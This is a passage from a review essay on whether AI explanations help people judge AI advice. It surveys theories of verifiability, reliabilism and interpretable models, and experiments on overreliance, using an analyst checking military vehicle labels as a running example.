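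Whether an explanation can show that an output is right depends more on the question than on the form of the explanation. If a program highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives Albert Einstein's birthplace as Ulm, a reader can confirm where he was born. The same kind of highlighting can't confirm that a film review is positive, because a reviewer who uses enthusiastic phrases may go on to call the film terrible.

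Small changes to the question can also affect whether an explanation helps. If the task is to find which of three exits has the shortest route, Fok and Weld expect that drawing one route would not help much, but drawing the shortest route to each exit would. Similarly, evidence for "launcher" alone doesn't let an analyst compare that answer with "fuel truck" or "decoy". An explanation can also sometimes confirm an answer but not refute it. If the program's route crosses a wall, its reason is bad, but the maze may still have another way out.

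Fok and Weld describe two common ways explanations fail when they don't let a person check the answer. The AI may be wrong for a believable reason, so the person gets no warning from the explanation. Or the AI may be right for a bad reason, leading the person to reject a correct answer. Even a person who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch and saves no time.

To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether, in their judgment, the explanations let people verify the AI's answers. In all five where the explanations did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people also did better than either alone when they saw just the AI's answers and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made these judgments after the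 results were published.

On this account, the most useful explanation for the launcher analyst would be a link to a source, such as last week's photograph of the clearing. If a full recheck takes ten minutes and following a link takes two, rechecking the 22 unconvincing labels from the earlier example would take 220 minutes and catch 14 errors. Following the links for all 100 labels would take 200 minutes and, if the links were conclusive, catch all 20 errors. So an explanation can be valuable even if it looks equally convincing for right and wrong labels at first glance, as long as a quick check then shows which labels are right.

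The theory also implies that an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it shows the way the model reached its answer, is mostly irrelevant to a single decision. A route through the maze is good evidence even if a different program drew it afterwards. A printout of the model's numerical weights would be completely faithful, but no analyst could use it to check the answer.

Guo and colleagues dispute the claim that explanations must be verifiable to help. They start from a theorem that an ideal reasoner who already had the input and the output would learn nothing from an explanation, because a program computes the explanation from those two. Anyone who offers an explanation is therefore assuming that people miss some of the information in the input. The explanation may help them use more of that information without verifying anything. For example, a note that the model performs badly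 on woodland scenes can lead the analyst to give more weight to what they see in the picture, even though the note is no evidence about this particular vehicle.

This suggests that before agencies build any explanation tool, they could estimate how much an ideal reader of the data could gain. In an example about whether to perform a biopsy, Guo and colleagues estimate that such a reader would do about 25% better than someone who made the same choice for every patient. The explanations alone provided much less of that gain, so doctors would still have had to get most of it from the X-rays and records.

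Their objection is a good one against Fok and Weld's claim that explanations are useful only when they let people verify the output. It weakens the practical advice less, because an explanation the analyst can check is still the safest kind to offer when nobody has measured how people respond to other kinds.

### Whether a track record is enough

An official could also ignore explanations and check how often the software has been right. The best-known argument for this comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies mood. Surgeons had a clear and plausible theory that radical mastectomy would stop breast cancer from returning because it removed more tissue, but trials showed that the theory was false. If tested results are more dependable than the theories behind them,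 it seems perverse to prefer a less accurate model because it can explain its output. Some have called this preference a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that matters because a system can't help patients if their doctors won't use it.

Reliabilism is the philosophical position that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applied this position to computer simulations and named four grounds for trusting them: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge.

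*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the position to machine learning and warns against treating a high score as sufficient. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%, which suggests that it had found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán argues that this would not justify calling anyone a criminal, because the network had no connection to any established knowledge about crime. An explanation would not have fixed this, because it would have pointed to the curve of the mouth or the distance between the eyes, which are poor reasons to call someone a criminal even if the software reports them faithfully.

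Durán's version of reliabilism thus still requires experts to be able to say why the method suits the problem, though they need not explain each output. For the launcher software, this might mean showing that radar can in principle distinguish a launcher from a truck of the same length.

A track record is also weaker evidence about unfamiliar cases. Durán cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. The launcher software's 80% record might be weak evidence of its accuracy in woodland, although the analyst could see from retrieved training images that the case is unusual.

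Enemy deception makes this problem worse. Intelligence analysts often face an adversary who is "working hard to deceive them" (*Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, 2021). An army that learns what the software looks for can put tubes on trucks to fool it, and last year's accuracy figure will not reflect that. Deception also makes explanations less useful. If decoys raise the share of wrong labels with convincing explanations from 30% to 80%, the useful explanations in the table's second column become nearly useless, like those in the first. Evidence that the enemy would find harder to fake at the same time, such as an intercepted radio message, offers better protection.

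The reply I find hardest to dismiss concerns facts that the model lacked.

Durán also discusses a neural network that predicted pneumonia risk and ranked patients with asthma as low risk. The prediction was accurate for the hospitals in the data because they gave these patients intensive care, which lowered their risk. A doctor who sent an asthma patient home because of the low score would have made a dangerous mistake, even though the score was accurate.

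Defenders of track records can argue that a clear statement of the tested use would have prevented the mistake, because the data supported predictions about patients under normal care, not decisions about who needed care. Such a statement works if someone foresees the misuse. It helps less when an analyst has just read that a fuel convoy is due on the road beside the wood. To combine that report with the label, the analyst needs to know whether the label already reflects the road traffic, which an accuracy figure cannot show.

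### Models simple enough to read

Rudin proposes building models that people can read directly instead of explaining opaque ones. She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

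Rudin rejects the common objection that simple models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as ages and dates. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person, but a model with three rules predicts rearrest equally well using only age and the number of past crimes. In her work on New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by correcting the data, which being able to interpret the results helped them do.

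People can more easily adjust for facts a model leaves out when they can read the model. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If the model were three rules on a page, a judge could see the omission and adjust for it. Shorter inputs also reduce the chance of data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain at least one error.

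However, a judge who can read the rules can check only that the court applied them correctly. The judge still can't check whether this person will be arrested again, because that is a forecast. The argument also doesn't carry over easily to the launcher software, which works on pixels. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but she thinks designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. Her argument is strongest for tasks such as scoring visa applications or security clearances, where the inputs are mostly facts on a form.

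Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, reply that an approximate explanation can still be useful, just as scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. A doctor who can predict how the output would change if a symptom were absent has some grasp of the system and can better decide how much weight to give the output. They also point out that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements.

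### Human reasons and the double standard

Good evidence shows that experts misreport their own reasoning. In a passage reproduced in Intel Today's *Intelligence* (2016), the CIA veteran Richards Heuer writes that experienced analysts use much less of the available information than they think, and that a few factors largely determine their judgements. Extra information generally made them more confident but not more accurate. An analyst's written reasons may therefore be as much a rationalisation as a language model's.

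Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, conclude from evidence of this kind that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. The public seems to do so too. Bonezzi (2022) reports three experiments in which people demanded more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. This preference could do harm if the algorithm is more accurate. The Psychologist rightly stresses that condition, because someone has to show in each field that the algorithm is more accurate.

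Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* opposes the argument that concern about opaque AI needing to be more transparent is mistaken because such AI is already at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The weak step seems to be the inference from the comparison to the conclusion, because people and machines could both be less transparent than a decision to strike requires. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* goes further and argues that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms.

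One practical difference is that a person can be questioned, as *AI in Cardiac Imaging* notes. A commander can ask an analyst whether the shape might be a fuel tank and watch the analyst go back to the picture. Language models can also answer questions, but a fluent answer helps only if a wrong label would have made it different or easier to fault. The same standard applies to the analyst's answer, and both the analyst and the model may fail to meet it.

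In US intelligence, the formal standard for explanation is stricter for analysts than for AI. *ICD 203*, the directive on analytic standards, says analysts' products should explain how uncertainties affect the analysis, including how far a judgement depends on assumptions. The 2020 ethics framework calls for explainable AI methods only "to the extent practicable".

### Reasons that show what would change the conclusion

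*ICD 203* also says that products should, where appropriate, identify indicators that would make major judgements more or less certain. Identifying them can make an output more valuable without making it more likely to be true.

Suppose two labels each have a calibrated 70% chance of being right. The first depends mainly on a tube that could be either a missile or a fuel pipe, and a drone could find out which in ten minutes. The second depends on a faint texture across the whole radar image, and no available sensor would help check it. The commander can do much more with the first label, even though both are equally likely to be wrong. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends a similar exercise for human judgements, in which analysts identify the few critical items a conclusion rests on and consider what would follow if those items were wrong or misleading.

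Such reasons also help an analyst see when an output may be out of date. If the software labelled the vehicle a launcher partly because a missile brigade was nearby, and the brigade left yesterday, the analyst knows to run the software again. Without the reason, the analyst would not know to update the old label and score on the map.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would change the model's answer, which may not be what should change the analyst's mind. The software might switch to "truck" if the tube disappeared, but the analyst has to know that a crew can lower a real launcher's tube or cover it with a net. Faithfulness hardly matters when a person can check a route by tracing it through a maze, but it is essential here because if the label really depended on the road junction, a drone sent to photograph the tube would be looking at the wrong thing.

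## Experiments in which people judge AI advice with and without explanations

Fok and Weld expect explanations to help only where people can use them to check an answer, while Rudin expects people to make better use of a model they can read. Researchers can test such claims by collecting cases with known answers, such as photographs of vehicles that specialists have identified, and asking people to judge them. Some people work alone, some see the AI's answer, and some see the answer with an explanation. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the explanation.

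*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) used this design for a choice between two options. The AI's predictions tended to help people, but explaining the predictions brought no specific further improvement.

An average result like this can hide two opposite effects. If heatmaps make analysts more likely to accept every launcher label, the analysts will make fewer mistakes when the software is right and more when it is wrong, and their overall accuracy may hardly change. Many experiments therefore report results separately for right and wrong advice. An explanation that helps people tell the two apart should lead them to reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, or to accept more right advice without accepting more wrong advice.

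### When people and AI are about equally accurate

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight earlier results that seemed to favour explanations. In one, people working alone sorted fake hotel reviews from genuine ones with 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing. With an AI that explained its answers they reached 75%, but the AI alone scored 87%. In the other seven results, too, people did better with the AI's help than without it, but not as well as the AI alone.

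When an AI is that much better than its users, they have few chances to catch its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Some participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive or negative, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered logic questions from the US law school admission test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. In pilot studies, people without AI help had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the logic questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 took part in each version of each task.

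Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. For the logic questions, the researchers supplied short written arguments, which had the same tone whether the answer was right or wrong.

On the beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, a higher rate than the AI alone or people without its help. People who also saw highlights for the AI's answer were right 88% of the time. No kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate than the confidence score did in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

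The researchers tried several remedies. They highlighted the evidence for both possible answers, or did so only when the AI was unsure, and they replaced the AI's highlights with phrases that one of them had picked by hand. None significantly raised accuracy, but participants liked the hand-picked highlights. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw them rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score.

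*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) reports a similar result for heatmaps on images. The heatmaps did not improve accuracy. Good and poor ones had nearly the same effect, so people probably weren't using what the heatmaps showed.

### Models that people can read

Rudin's proposal avoids some of these problems, because a readable model needs no separate explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested readable models in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a simple formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and another amount for each square foot. Some people could read the formula, while others saw only the price it produced. Some had a version with two inputs and others a version with eight, but both gave the same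 price for nearly every apartment. Any difference in behaviour therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

People who could read the two-input formula were best at predicting the price it would give. On ordinary apartments, they did not follow it more closely than other participants did, although doing so would have improved their estimates.

The researchers also included two apartments that the formula overpriced because it left out the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who could see the formula stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not. This result conflicts with Rudin's suggestion that a judge who can read a model will notice what it leaves out and adjust for it. For the other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model made the best estimates, and those who could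 read the formula made the worst.

The most likely reason is that reading the formula distracted people from the apartment. In another of the experiments, a note warned people that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The disadvantage also shrank when people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model. A plain warning that the image looks unlike the training data could help the launcher analyst more than seeing the model's weights.

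The finding about errors is based on only two apartments, one of which the researchers invented. But they found the same result when they repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to normal American levels, and again in the later experiment among people who did not get the warning note. Rudin can still argue that readable models have other benefits that the experiments did not test, such as letting experts find mistakes in the data before anyone uses the model.

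### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 to help users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. The agency's user studies had 12,700 participants in total, according to Turek's slides for the agency, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. A researcher guided about 1,900 of them, and the rest worked unsupervised, for example on a crowdsourcing site.

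Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. The slides also say that explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong and are particularly valuable for unusual cases, which seems to contradict Bansal and colleagues.

Turek gives no effect sizes for these conclusions and does not link them to particular tasks, so they are weaker evidence than the published experiments. They may also combine different measures of success. In one of the programme's studies, radiologists saw example images that explained how an algorithm diagnosed a collapsed lung. They then predicted the algorithm's answer better than they predicted whether the patient had the condition. The apartment experiments found the same gap between understanding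 a model and judging the case. If "helpful" includes helping people predict the AI's mistakes, explanations could count as helpful without helping anyone reach the right answer.

### Pooled results

According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions had no further effect. Because a meta-analysis combines many experiments, one unusual task is less likely to distort its result.

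*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread in scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either figure. The researchers suggested that the field might put less effort into both.

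This evidence about explanations is indirect because it compares experiments that used them with experiments that did not, and those experiments also differed in their tasks and participants. The 2022 analysis addressed the narrower and more relevant question of what an explanation adds to a prediction. Its result agrees with the 2024 one, which makes both more believable.

Most of these experiments involved older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002).

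That could mean language models give more useful explanations than earlier systems did. But the analysis was exploratory, the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and they warn that such a link may reflect other features of the same experiments. Explanations could also produce a larger gain over people alone simply by making people accept more advice from an AI that was better than they were.

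### The used-car experiment

Mishra and colleagues separated these possibilities in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, none of them car dealers or professional appraisers, whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant judged 16 cars from photographs and technical details, with advice from GPT-5.1. Three car experts had determined the correct answers beforehand. The researchers picked the cars so that the advice was correct for 12 of the 16.

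Half of the participants saw the advice alone and half saw it with a written explanation. Explanations led participants to accept correct advice more often (74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9%). Participants rejected incorrect advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose by about three points, and explanations improved reliance on the researchers' preregistered test. However, the researchers warn against reading this as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

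Their caution is justified. On these figures, 77.8% of the advice that people accepted without an explanation was right, compared with 78.2% of the advice they accepted with one. If analysts screening launcher labels for a commander behaved the same way, they would pass on more labels with explanations than without, and almost the same proportion would be false. But the evidence about wrong advice comes from only 16 different cars, so the experiment could have missed a small effect in either direction.

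None of the groups did as well as the AI. Their accuracy ranged from 62% to 67%, while anyone who accepted every piece of advice would have scored 75%. When participants overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

The researchers had also asked GPT-5.1 for two separate assessments of each car, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the technical details. Half of the participants saw these alongside the overall advice, so they could tell whether the two assessments agreed. The researchers had arranged the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, which meant that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right.

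When the two assessments agreed, showing them still made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Acceptance of right advice rose from 70.8% to 80.0%, and rejection of wrong advice fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

Both assessments came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Still, it was not unreasonable for participants to take agreement as a good sign, since it often is one outside an experiment and they received no feedback that could have taught them otherwise. An intelligence analyst could face the same problem if one company's software processed both a radar image and a photograph of the same vehicle. Two matching "launcher" labels would look like independent confirmation, and the analyst would need to know how the software worked to see that they might not be.

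### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

A short calculation shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide. In a task with two possible answers, such as "reasonable" and "too high", a person who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer. If p is the share of advice that is right, then:

Change in accuracy = p × (rise in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice)

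Suppose explanations make people 5 percentage points more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the accuracy of their decisions changes by 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 5, a rise of 2.5 points. If the AI is right 40% of the time, the change is 0.40 × 5 − 0.60 × 5, a fall of 1 point. The explanations and people's ability to judge them are the same in both cases.

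An agency could move from one case to the other without noticing. Software that identifies launchers might classify 75% of vehicles correctly in a test but only 40% after the enemy deploys decoys. Explanations that appeared to improve analysts' decisions during the test would then make their decisions worse.

Accuracy also weights every mistake equally. If analysts reviewed 1,000 launcher labels, of which 750 were right, and accepted them at the rates found in the used-car experiment, explanations would lead them to accept about 35 more right labels and 6 more wrong ones, raising overall accuracy by 2.9 points. But if striking a fuel truck is more than about six times as bad as missing a launcher, the explanations would do more harm than good. The increase in wrong labels accepted is uncertain, since the experiment could not distinguish it from zero, but a commander would want to know it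 before relying on the gain in accuracy.

The outlook is slightly worse when there are more than two possible answers, because an analyst who rightly rejects the AI's answer may still choose another wrong one. For example, they may reject "launcher" but choose "fuel truck" when the vehicle is a decoy.

### Fluent reasons from a language model

The explanations in the older experiments were mostly highlights, heatmaps and formulas. Language models write reasons in ordinary prose, which is easier to read and may be more persuasive. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared prose with highlights. In the experiment, 47 trained tutors and 48 members of an online panel judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort instead of talent. GPT-4's advice was right 80% of the time. Each participant judged 20 cases with each of five displays, including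 one that showed only GPT-4's answer and one that added its written reasoning.

The reasoning made people accept significantly more of both right and wrong advice, while highlights did not significantly increase acceptance of either. No type of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy. The tutors spent about 10 seconds on each case with the reasoning and 6 seconds without it.

The table shows the formula's results for both experiments. In each cell with an arrow, the left figure is for advice alone and the right figure is for advice with written reasons.

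| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy in the experiment | Change in accuracy if the AI were right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used-car participants | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | 62.4% → 65.4% | +0.5 points |
| Trained tutors | 79.4% → 84.4% | 66.0% → 75.0% | 70.3% → 72.6% | −3.4 points |
| Online panel | 86.6% → 88.5% | 75.5% → 79.7% | 74.2% → 74.8% | −1.8 points |

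When GPT-4's advice came with written reasoning, the tutors accepted right advice 5 percentage points more often and wrong advice 9 points more often. They became worse at telling right advice from wrong, but their accuracy still rose slightly because GPT-4 was usually right. A manager who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the reasoning helped. The last column assumes that people would accept advice from a worse AI at the same rates, but they might not if they noticed its mistakes.

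People might well not notice GPT-4's mistakes, because it made them on cases that people also found hard. Without AI advice, both groups got more than half of those cases wrong. As a result, people seldom resisted a fluent argument for the wrong answer.

Like *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, these two experiments mostly repeat the earlier pattern, though prose explanations may be more persuasive than highlights. Fluent explanations can still help people who underuse a good AI by persuading them to rely on it more. But an agency could get that benefit more easily by telling its staff how often the AI is right.

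### When explanations exposed errors

Some experiments found that explanations helped, and a few found that they helped people catch mistakes. The clearest case is Bansal and colleagues' test with book reviews. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights for its answer were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. The same kind of explanation made people less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions.

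People working alone would not have made most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews. Participants learned after each answer whether it was right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and became warier of it, despite the persuasive effect of the highlights. They caution that other differences between the tasks may have contributed.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a gain in a task closer to image analysis. People inspecting pictures of electronic products for defects were more precise when the AI explained its assessment, and they worked just as fast, at about 4.5 seconds per image. Inspectors can confirm a visible fault by looking, so an explanation that shows them where it is also gives them the evidence. This fits Fok and Weld's account, but the AI alone detected 92.9% of the defects, so people could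 have improved a lot simply by following it more often.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people judged the fat content of food with help from an AI. Explanations raised their accuracy from 68% to 74% and also increased trust. Bansal and colleagues put the AI's own accuracy in this experiment at 75%, so participants could have got nearly all of the gain by deferring to it. Only 19 people received the AI's advice without explanations.

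Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies to find out why explanations had helped in one but not the other. Three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions in a task about spotting deceptive texts, where few readers know which words tend to indicate a fake. In a task about judging the sentiment of texts, the explanations contained little useful information that people had not already picked up, since most readers can tell whether a review is positive.

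Contradictions can also alert people to possible errors. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on incorrect outputs. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier study of images in which people became more likely to question the AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted. When both explanations were misleading in the same way, they reinforced each other. But in the used-car experiment, people ignored visible disagreement, perhaps because the display included no explanation of what the disagreement meant.

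In the successful cases, therefore, either people could recognise the AI's mistake for themselves or the explanation gave them something new to examine. An AI that makes obvious mistakes is easier to supervise but performs worse. Explanations that point to new evidence look more promising for the launcher analyst, because they do not depend on the software making mistakes the analyst would have spotted anyway.

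### Whether expertise helps

Most participants in these experiments knew little about the task, while an imagery analyst has years of training, so the results may not apply to analysts. Experts might recognize a bad explanation that would mislead a crowd worker.

The tutors in the experiment by Chen and colleagues were more sceptical of the AI than the online panel, but no better at judging when its advice was wrong. Across all five displays, they gave the same wrong answer as the AI on 66% of the cases it got wrong, compared with 74% for the panel. But they also made more mistakes on the cases it got right (20% compared with 13%), and their overall accuracy was lower.

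Comparing these tutors with the panel is a weak test of expertise, however, because the tutors' average age was 22 and, without AI, they did no better than the panel. A fairer test needs experts who are better at the task.

The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues sorted experiments by whether people or the AI performed better alone. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), but when people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). In one study that they discuss, people recognised birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an analyst's own skill matters more than any explanation,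 and the analyst's advantage may disappear as the software overtakes human performance.

The experiment in *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) came closest to the launcher analyst's job. Hood, who worked at the US agency for satellite intelligence, recruited 75 analysts with a background in satellite imagery, of whom 47 finished. They had about eight years' experience on average. They counted four-door sedans in blurry satellite images, with advice from what they believed was an AI. Some saw only its recommended number, while others saw six estimates with a table of statistics and instructions for working out which estimate was best.

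Analysts with the table made an average of 3.9 counting errors, compared with 6.1 for those without it. They disliked the AI less but did not rely on its advice more than the others did.

This is a rare positive result with real analysts, but it isn't good evidence that they understood the AI better. There was no working AI, because Hood had generated the recommended numbers at random around the true count, and the statistics didn't describe any real analysis of the images. Perhaps the competing estimates prompted analysts to count more carefully, though Hood measured engagement and found no difference between the groups. In a follow-up, analysts and editors from the intelligence agencies looked for errors in a text, and those who could choose between the short and the detailed format did better whichever one they chose. Both results suggest that how software presents advice can affect analysts'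 work even when the explanation contains no information.

### The limits of laboratory studies

Apart from Hood's analysts, few participants in these experiments did anything like intelligence work, and little depended on their answers. The used-car participants received £2.50 whether they were right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues paid bonuses for accuracy, but the average total payment on the review tasks was $3.35. It isn't clear whether higher stakes would make analysts check the AI's advice more, for fear of causing a wrongful strike, or less, because a commander is waiting for an answer. Chen and colleagues raise a similar concern that busy teachers might follow the AI without reading its explanations.

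The sessions were also short, typically about 15 minutes. An analyst who uses the same software for a year could learn that it confuses launchers with fuel trucks, or could stop reading explanations that had never mattered. Researchers cannot observe either change in a single session. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their pooled estimates do not establish effects on learning or on whether people keep their skills.

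Researchers choose how often the AI is wrong, and they usually include enough errors to measure how people respond to them. The advice was wrong in half of the cases in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, a quarter in the used-car experiment and a fifth in the tutoring experiment. If deployed software is wrong once in 200 cases, an analyst may go for days without seeing a mistake and could become less vigilant, which a 16-case session would not capture. However, software used on unfamiliar terrain or against a deceptive enemy could be wrong more often than in any of these experiments.

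The cases in these experiments are clearer than real ones. Bansal and colleagues removed ambiguous reviews because they needed an agreed correct label to score answers. An analyst's hardest images are ambiguous, some because an enemy has made them so. None of these experiments included an opponent trying to produce convincing explanations for false labels.

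## Experiments on getting people to check AI advice

In most of the experiments described so far, participants could accept the AI's answer without checking anything. Other researchers have tried to change this by making people think before they see the advice, making the advice quicker to check, or giving people evidence instead of an argument. These changes usually take extra time, and they can make people more suspicious of all advice, so that they reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

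### Making people think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick judgement so that the person has to think. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways of doing this. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. It correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates 75% of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

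When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its advice 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% under cognitive forcing. The share who found the right ingredient was 8% with immediate advice, 27% under cognitive forcing and 49% with no AI.

Forcing barely changed accuracy across all questions (57%, compared with 56% without it), because people rejected a lot more wrong advice but also a little more right advice. The AI alone would have scored 75%. These figures imply that accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%.

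The three versions did not differ measurably, so an agency could choose between them by how much time each takes. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 100 launcher labels would take 50 minutes. Deciding first takes as long as the analyst needs to study the image, but it leaves a record of unaided answers. The agency would need that record to calculate the reliance measures of Schemmer and colleagues.

Users may resist either version. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an agency that chooses software by polling its users could easily choose badly. The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who chose the best replacement when the AI's advice was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

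Having people decide first does not make an uninformative explanation useful. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw its explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, while their confidence rose. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done far better by accepting every AI answer. The reported statistics imply that the study had only about 27 participants.

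### Making the advice cheaper to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. They tested this with mazes, which Fok and Weld also use to illustrate verification. Participants chose which of four exits led out, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, and others also saw its route highlighted. When the answer was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

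In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlights reduced overreliance on mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. They also raised accuracy on the largest mazes, so people were not simply rejecting more advice. A person can solve a small maze about as quickly as they can check someone else's route, but following a drawn route through a large maze saves a lot of work.

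The format of the explanation mattered too. Some people received the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They relied on wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation. Language models' explanations are also usually text, which an analyst would have to compare with the image piece by piece.

Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. This is some evidence that higher stakes make people check more, although a small bonus is a poor proxy for responsibility for a strike.

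In one version, the route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, and few real systems could copy it. A program that can detect an illegal step could discard the route and look for another. Launcher software cannot mark its false labels in blue, because it cannot detect them.

### Evidence or argument

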